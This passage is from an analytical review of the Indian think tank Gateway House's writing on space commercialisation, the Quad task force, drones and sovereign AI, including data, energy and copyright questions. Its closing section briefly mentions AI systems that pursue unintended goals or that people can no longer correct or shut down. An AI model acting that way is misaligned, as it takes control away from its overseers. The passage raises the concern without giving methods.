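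Giri's other proposal was to make planetary exploration profitable. *Commercialising Planetary Exploration is Imperative* (2021), written for the newspaper Mint, argued that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the state space agency, should open its planetary missions to private companies. They could build instruments and sell data from Mars to anyone planning research stations, factories or cities there. Nobody is building these yet, so the most likely customers for now are governments, and a company selling to them would still depend on public budgets. In February 2021 Giri forecast that the world space economy would reach $4 trillion by 2040, but by April his forecast was $3 trillion.

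More recently, Giri has been defending ISRO. In *The Enduring Logic of ISRO*, he criticises people who think that the commercial sector will lead innovation and that the public agency is no longer important. This is consistent with his earlier articles, in which he asked ISRO to admit companies rather than make way for them, but his emphasis has clearly changed.

India now has a space policy, but he still isn't satisfied. He told StratNews Global in *Needed* that the policy is mostly an economic document and that a real strategy would cover national security and supply chains. His complaint about slow progress is partly out of date. India's first two Moon missions were eleven years apart, but the third landed in 2023, four years after the second, and Jatan.Space's *India’s Chandrayaan 4 lunar sampling mission cross-pollinates science, rockets, governance* gives 2028 as the projected launch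 date for the next.

### The Quad task force

Gateway House made its most organised attempt to choose partners in 2021. It picked five subjects for economic and technological cooperation among the Quad countries, recruited 31 experts to study them, and acted as the group's secretariat. The co-chairs were Lisa Curtis of the Center for a New American Security, who had handled South Asia at the White House until that January, and Surjit Bhalla, India's executive director at the International Monetary Fund. The group first met on 23 March and published the *Quad Economy and Technology Task Force Report* (2021) five months later. Kripalani said in Gateway House's press release (2021) that the pandemic had "underlined dependencies and vulnerabilities" in all four countries.

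| Field | Main proposals | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | Faster vaccine production, through licences rather than a patent waiver | A Quad vaccine group, set up before the task force met |
| Critical minerals | Deep financial markets like those for oil and bullion; monitoring of takeovers | A Quad Critical Minerals Initiative in July 2025, to diversify supply |
| Financial technology and cyber security | Common standards; financial technology for developing countries | A Senior Cyber Group, announced in September 2021 |
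| Space and 6G | A joint strategy for 6G standards, with a specialist sub-group | A space working group; cooperation on 5G and 6G |
| Undersea cables | An independent cable provider with public and private backing | A Quad cable partnership |

Governments have acted in all five fields, but seldom in the form the task force proposed. Myers (2024) reports in *The Quad in 2024* that the Quad had six working groups by that year, including ones for technology, space and cyber security. ANU National Security College's *The ASEAN-Quad partnership in undersea cables* discusses how the Partnership for Cable Connectivity and Resilience could work with South-East Asian countries. In May 2026 the four Quad foreign ministers promised to protect cables from sabotage (Balachandran, 2026, *QUAD To Safeguard Undersea Cables Against Chinese Disruptions*). Neither the partnership nor the promise creates the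 proposed independent provider. On 6G, *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026), from the American telecommunications agency NTIA, contains a joint pledge by governments to cooperate, but it refers to "like-minded nations" and is not a Quad strategy.

The task force's influence on this is doubtful. According to Gateway House's own timeline, the Quad's leaders set up groups on vaccines and technology on 12 March 2021, eleven days before the task force first met. The strongest case for its influence is in cyber security, because the leaders announced the Senior Cyber Group a month after the report asked for common standards, and Curtis would have known whom to send the report to. But officials usually spend more than a month preparing summit announcements.

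A lack of money has held the Quad back more than a lack of ideas. Haqqani and Pande point out in *Can the Quad Challenge China in the Indo-Pacific?* that no member has committed enough to match China's spending on infrastructure abroad. When the United States Studies Centre in Sydney published *How the Quad can deliver in a new strategic era*, the leaders had not met since September 2024, although the working groups were still meeting at least once a month.

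### Drones and the problem with partners

Narasimhan extended the military side of the argument in *Drones are the game-changer* (2025), written weeks after the war with Pakistan. Small drones can cost a hundredth or even a thousandth as much as a fighter aircraft, they put no pilot at risk, and a swarm can overwhelm air defences. He described how India first sent decoys to draw out Pakistani radar and missile batteries, then sent armed drones. He noted that China had ordered up to a million attack drones for delivery by 2026. He advised India to identify such technologies early and have government, universities and industry develop them together.

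India's problem was more with making drones than with spotting them early. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that India has long struggled to produce medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. It is buying MQ-9Bs from the United States, and the Indian firm Larsen & Toubro has agreed to build drones with the American company General Atomics. *Operation Sindoor triggers drone warfare reset in India’s security doctrine* (Mishra, 2025) reports concern about Chinese components in many smaller Indian models. Drones assembled in India to deter China could therefore still depend on Chinese parts.

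Progress on drones in 2026 is mixed. The Tribune's *Operation Sindoor accelerated indigenous drone development and counter-measures* reports that drones have been developed and brought into service faster since the war, and DW expects domestic manufacturers to supply most of a large new order. But according to NIICE's *The Coming Military Drone Moment in India*, several drones from state defence laboratories, including long-endurance models, were still in trials.

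The two halves of Gateway House's advice conflict over drones. Buying from the United States gives India a capable aircraft sooner, but it can also take orders and engineers away from an Indian design, and it gives Washington some say over spare parts and upgrades. Partners also change their plans. In March 2026 the United States gave up its planned space station in lunar orbit, according to The Perfect Voice, after other countries had committed hardware to it. Partners' interests can differ, too. The task force preferred licensing to a waiver of vaccine patents, but the Indian and South African governments had proposed the waiver in October 2020.

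NatStrat's *Drone Warfare Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow* (2026) argues for making drones at home because partnerships can change. The best case for partnership is that no country can make everything, and that dependence is much less dangerous when it runs both ways. This is what the task force meant by a "virtuous cycle of interdependence". Working with France, as Giri suggests, would add a second safeguard by giving India more than one supplier. Domestic capacity makes India a better partner, since it has something to offer and can cope if a supplier refuses. ISAS's *India's National Security Strategy* makes the related point that technology now shapes India's partnerships as well as its defences.

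I find this reply convincing for software and satellite launches, where India has skills that others want.

It is weaker for undersea cables, where India was "barely present" according to a 2022 summary on Gateway House's site, and for large drones, where India would mainly be a customer.

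## What does it say about artificial intelligence?

Gateway House's recent articles on artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about whether India can achieve "sovereign AI", meaning a state's ability to build, run and regulate AI without depending on foreign suppliers. The writers differ on how much independence this requires. Ashish Bharadwaj, the law dean who wrote the three main articles of 2026, wants India to control some of the technology and is content for it to get the rest from abroad. That aim is sensible, but he covers electricity and data law much better than the question of which parts India needs to control.

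### Sanskrit, farms and factories

Some of the early writing was philosophical. In *Taking the artificial out of AI* (March 2020), Chaitanya Giri, then the space fellow, argued that India's progress would depend on combining its own philosophies with the natural sciences. Pandey and Ahmad, two research interns at the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, an industry forum, then based their *Position Statement on India's AI Adoption Approach* on one of Giri's articles, probably this one. They recommended Nyaya and Vaisheshika, two ancient schools of Indian philosophy, because these schools study how people reach valid knowledge through perception and inference. They also warned that engineers dominated AI research and that the field's idea of intelligence was too narrowly human.

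A year later, at a United Nations conference, Giri (2021), in *Natural intelligence is vital for AI ethics*, proposed Sanskrit as a language for thinking about AI ethics. He told the audience that he was an astrochemist and no expert in AI or linguistics. His evidence was the word *neeti* (ethics), which forms compounds such as *rajneeti* (statecraft), *ranneeti* (warcraft) and *arthneeti* (economics), so that what is right depends on the setting. But English speakers also distinguish business ethics from the ethics of war, and Giri didn't explain how a developer would build any of this into a system. (He also called Sanskrit the ancestor of all Indo-European languages. Linguists regard it as one branch of the family, alongside Greek and Latin.)

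Other articles from those years treated AI as a tool for development. In 2021 Gateway House published pieces on video analysis in factories, and in 2022 on farm productivity. In 2023 it called for a national AI strategy with more money for research. Sovereignty became the main theme only in 2026.

### Mythos and the hybrid model

Gateway House published Bharadwaj's first article, *India's quest for sovereign AI*, on 7 May 2026. It starts with Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released in April. Bharadwaj says Mythos can find "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, across entire operating systems without human help. Anthropic presents this as an advance for defenders, but Bharadwaj sees a "master key" in foreign hands that leaves India's financial system and critical infrastructure dependent on one company's goodwill.

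The danger is real, but "master key" overstates it. A flaw stops being useful once the software's maker fixes it and users install the update, so the model's owner has only a temporary advantage.

Bharadwaj's remedy also doesn't match the threat. He wants India to build on its digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that include Aadhaar identity numbers and the payment network UPI. He also wants a national pool of 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and Indian designs for 2-nanometre chips. None of this would stop a foreign model from finding holes in the software Indian banks use. As with the cyber attacks Sameer Patil described, the attacker doesn't have to supply India with anything. Early access to Mythos for Indian security teams would help, and so would an Indian model with similar abilities, but Bharadwaj discusses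 neither. The chip designs would not even end India's dependence on foreign suppliers, because no Indian factory can make chips that fine.

The article is more persuasive as a case for Indian rules. Bharadwaj reports a demand in New Delhi for absolute self-reliance, or "digital swaraj", after the independence movement's word for self-rule. He recommends a milder, hybrid approach in which India uses global technology, adapts it to local needs and makes it follow Indian law. He thinks this could appeal to developing countries that want to depend on neither American companies nor the Chinese state, and writes that India is offering its DPI and low-cost AI models to more than 45 countries. UPI shows that a government can set common standards and let private companies compete on top of them, but it is weaker evidence that India can supply the models, which cost far more to build and go out of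 date quickly.

Two of Bharadwaj's legal claims need correcting. He dates the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to 2024, but it is from 2023, the date he gave in August. He also writes that rules of February 2026 give platforms three hours to take down AI-generated misinformation. *Platform Accountability and Women's Digital Safety in India*, an article from DAU, an Indian university, says the three-hour limit applies to any lawful order sent to a platform and replaces a 36-hour limit. The rule therefore covers more than AI-generated content, but it is weaker against deepfakes than Bharadwaj suggests, because a fake can spread for days before anyone issues an order.

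### The electricity bill

In July, Bharadwaj and Sairah Zahoor, a law student, turned to energy, over which India has much more control. Governments usually define sovereign AI by a checklist of chips, computing capacity, data and models, with talent connecting them. In Gateway House's *The missing pillar of India's sovereign AI* (2026), they point out that Nvidia, which sells the chips, did much to popularise this list. They want to add energy to it, because a country can own everything on the list and still lack the electricity to run it.

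Their Indian example is the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that funds computing capacity, models, data, skills and AI safety work. Its budget is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion by their conversion. They write that its shared pool passed 34,000 GPUs by mid-2025 and that the target is 100,000 by the end of 2026. The first figure was already out of date, as Bharadwaj's August article gives a government count of more than 38,000 from March 2026. The pool had grown by about 4,000 GPUs in ten months and needed about 62,000 more in the remaining nine to meet the target.

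The energy forecast covers all Indian data centres, including private ones. Bharadwaj and Zahoor expect capacity to grow from about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) to between 4.5 and 10 GW by 2030, and annual demand to reach 40 to 57 terawatt-hours (TWh). Each gigawatt running without a break uses 8.76 TWh a year.

| Data-centre capacity | Use if fully loaded all year | Forecast for 2030 | Average load this implies |
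|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW (now) | About 11 TWh | | |
| 4.5 GW | About 39 TWh | 40 TWh | Just over 100% |
| 10 GW | About 88 TWh | 57 TWh | 65% |

If the two ranges belong together, 4.5 GW of data centres would have to run at slightly more than full capacity all year, while 10 GW would run at about two-thirds of capacity. There is no obvious reason for such a difference. The capacity figures may cover only the computers and not their cooling, which would make the lower figure possible but imply even lower use at the top of the range. More likely, the capacity and demand figures come from different forecasts. This matters for planning because 10 GW of data centres used as heavily as the 4.5 GW in the forecast would need about 89 TWh, more than 50% above the article's upper figure.

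The IndiaAI Mission would account for little of this growth. Even if each of its 100,000 GPUs drew 2 kilowatts, a high estimate that includes cooling, together they would need only 0.2 GW. Private data centres will therefore cause nearly all the growth. This weakens the paper's proposal to bring energy security into the mission, but strengthens its proposal to track AI as a separate category in national electricity planning. The Central Electricity Authority, the government's planning body for power, has made a start by including data centres in its ten-year plan for the first time.

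Bharadwaj and Zahoor are strongest when they discuss where power is available. Mumbai and Chennai have about three-fifths of India's working data-centre capacity, but their grids are the least able to take more load. Meanwhile, over 50 GW of renewable capacity was stranded in mid-2025 for lack of transmission lines. Even at a fifth of full output, which is modest for an Indian solar farm, 50 GW would produce about 88 TWh a year, as much as 10 GW of data centres could use. India therefore mainly lacks transmission lines and power after dark. To address both, Bharadwaj and Zahoor recommend giving transmission the same priority as computing, putting some new data centres where power is available, and combining storage with nuclear plants. They also suggest a standing council of the technology and power authorities, like the one Britain set up in 2025.

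China is their main example of foresight. Its government spent two decades building up power generation before AI needed it, and in 2022 began moving data centres to its western provinces, where electricity was plentiful and cheap.

Energy belongs less clearly under sovereignty. Electricity is mostly a domestic constraint on AI, because a foreign government that can block chip sales to India can't switch off the Indian grid. A country could have all the electricity it needs and still be just as dependent on Nvidia. Energy equipment is more closely tied to sovereignty, since India was still seeking Chinese investment in materials for solar cells when it relaxed its investment rules in 2026.

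### Whose data?

Bharadwaj's August article, *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (Gateway House, 2026), written with another law student, Nada Shawl, is the most careful of the three. In May he had treated DPI as the foundation for Indian AI. In August he and Shawl warn that the data in these systems isn't automatically available for training models.

They start with consent, which section 6 of the data protection act ties to a specified purpose. An organisation may process only the data that purpose requires. If someone shares a medical record to get treatment, a start-up that wants to train a model on it would need fresh consent or another legal basis. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 leave open how far the exceptions for research and "legitimate use" extend, so developers can't yet be sure where the limit is.

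The authors also worry that if the state releases suitable data on terms only large companies can meet, a public system will entrench those companies. Their model for wider access is the IndiaAI Mission's GPU pool, which is supplied by 14 providers and open to start-ups, universities and government bodies.

Their last concern is surveillance. AI lets officials infer far more from records the state already holds, for example by finding patterns across payments and welfare claims. Bharadwaj and Shawl apply the test from the Supreme Court's *Puttaswamy* privacy case, which requires an intrusion to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. This is the right test, but they don't mention that the data protection act allows the government to exempt its agencies on grounds such as security and public order. That exemption is probably the largest gap in the safeguards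 they describe. They also don't say which datasets India should release or which body should decide.

In an October article, Gateway House describes MahaVISTAAR, a service in the state of Maharashtra that adds AI to public systems and reaches farmers in remote areas and in many languages. Gateway House also reports that countries such as Ethiopia are adapting parts of the Indian approach. A farming service that works well would support the hybrid model better than the national chip plans do, because it depends on local languages and public records, where India has an advantage over foreign companies.

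### How much control is enough?

On 19 February 2026 Gateway House hosted a discussion between Glenn Gaffney, who once ran science and technology at the CIA, and Ketan Patel, who chairs the Institute of Strategic Intelligence and Intervention. According to Gateway House's two-sentence notice, *AI and great power projection* (2026), they discussed how technology concentrates wealth and geopolitical influence, and what AI means for policymaking. The notice doesn't include either man's arguments.

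The main objection to sovereign AI is also based on concentration. Bharadwaj and Zahoor themselves cite a Brookings Institution analysis arguing that almost no country can achieve full sovereignty, because a handful of suppliers dominate the minerals, chips, networks, data, talent and energy that AI requires. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* adds that each AI system has its own supply chain, so a country can't become self-reliant once and for all. It also judged India uncompetitive in computing. That judgement is a few years old, but the shared pool has not made India competitive, since American companies use single clusters several times as large.

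Most defenders of sovereign AI reply that India doesn't need the whole chain. The former foreign secretary Nirupama Rao calls the aim "strategic agency", meaning the ability to influence standards and "make choices that others must take seriously". According to IANS's *India's AI Strategy* (2026), this means accepting dependence but managing it by working with several partners and strengthening research at home. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, made a similar argument on 3 December, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). Bharadwaj's hybrid is consistent with these views.

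Selective control works well for public services. If a hospital runs a freely downloadable model on computers in India, a foreign supplier can refuse to sell it new chips but can't easily take back the ones it already has. A hospital that rents a model over the internet could lose access overnight. Selective control works less well for security, where an older model may be of little use against an attacker with the newest one, so it doesn't fully address Bharadwaj's initial worry about Mythos.

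Russia is a case in which the suppliers did leave. In August Gateway House published *The Kremlin*, in which Raveena Shivashankar, its digital media associate, mapped the ownership and state links of more than three dozen Russian AI companies. The research is original, and its method resembles that of the 2020 study of Chinese money in start-ups. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian companies lost access to Nvidia chips and Western cloud services. By 2023 the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the technology company Yandex had launched their own language models. The government paid for much of the recovery, for example through the Skolkovo technology hub, which offers tax exemptions and grants of up to $5 million.

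Shivashankar concludes that Russia has built a working sovereign system and that India can learn from it, but her own evidence is less encouraging. More than 100,000 technology workers have left since 2022, at least eight AI companies have moved abroad, and the founder of the digital bank Tinkoff says the Kremlin forced him to sell his stake. A law passed in July 2026 favours "trusted" models in state purchasing and requires AI to reflect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Her source for the emigration figure is a Council on Foreign Relations article whose title describes Russia as increasingly dependent on China. Russia has done impressively to keep AI running under sanctions, but it seems to have exchanged its earlier dependence for dependence on China.

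### Investors, chatbots and copyright

Gateway House has also considered whether India could gain from staying out of the AI boom. An article of 11 June 2026, *AI and its spin-off gains*, looked ahead to share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Gateway House's summary, investors might return to emerging markets once enthusiasm for AI stocks faded. This began to look right within weeks. The Jakarta Post's *Is India Asia's ultimate anti-AI trade* (2026) reported in August that South Korean and Taiwanese shares had stumbled since mid-June and that India was becoming an unlikely haven. But investors liked India because its listed companies had so little to do with AI, which is not the position Bharadwaj wants India to be in.

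Brijesh Singh, a senior police officer and Gateway House's adjunct fellow for cyber security, has written about more immediate risks. His *Lessons from the ChatGPT Confession Files* (2025) discusses private chatbot conversations that appeared in Google searches. Users had exposed these chats themselves by ticking a box that made a shared chat "discoverable", often without understanding it, and OpenAI later removed the option. Singh worries about India's outsourcing industry, which depends on foreign clients' trust. He advises companies to keep confidential data out of general-purpose chatbots, block public sharing links and train their staff. The advice is sound and unusually practical for Gateway House.

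His second article, *India's new laws hold platforms accountable* (The Sunday Guardian, 2025), returns to platforms' control over what people see. Singh argues that if engineers deliberately adjust a recommendation system to spread anger, and a violent clip goes viral, the company could be guilty of abetting a crime. He cites no case in which an Indian court has accepted this argument. He also gets some of the law wrong, attributing a cyber-stalking offence to section 354 of the new penal code, which is about threats of divine displeasure. But he asks that emergency orders be narrow, published and open to appeal, a welcome limit from an officer whose own service would gain power.

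Blaise Fernandes, who runs the record companies' trade body, has argued for protecting creative work from generative AI. The government has moved some way towards this position. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) reports that an Indian government committee rejected free use of copyrighted works for training and proposed a single licence with a single payment. Musicians whose recordings help to build a commercial product have a fair claim to payment, but Fernandes is not a neutral advocate, since his members would expect a share. Payment also makes sovereign AI more expensive. Bharadwaj notes in his May article that Indian developers need local data to train their models, and a licence fee will burden a start-up in Bengaluru more than it burdens Google.

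### AI that nobody controls

Many AI researchers worry about systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, or that people can no longer correct or shut down. Gateway House's lists of its AI articles from 2019 to October 2026 contain no title or summary on this subject. The articles by Bharadwaj, Singh and Shivashankar don't discuss it either, though some older articles may touch on it in passing.

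In his 2021 talk, Giri came closest to discussing how to keep machines under control. He said that machines able to reproduce themselves were "still far away", and that no species stays the most intelligent for long. But he took this as a reason to study the intelligence of dolphins, apes and bacteria.

The omission is natural for a think tank concerned with power between states. Its writers ask which government or company controls a technology, so they assume that somebody does. Bharadwaj describes Mythos as working "without human intervention", but he asks only whether India can trust Anthropic, not whether Anthropic can control Mythos.
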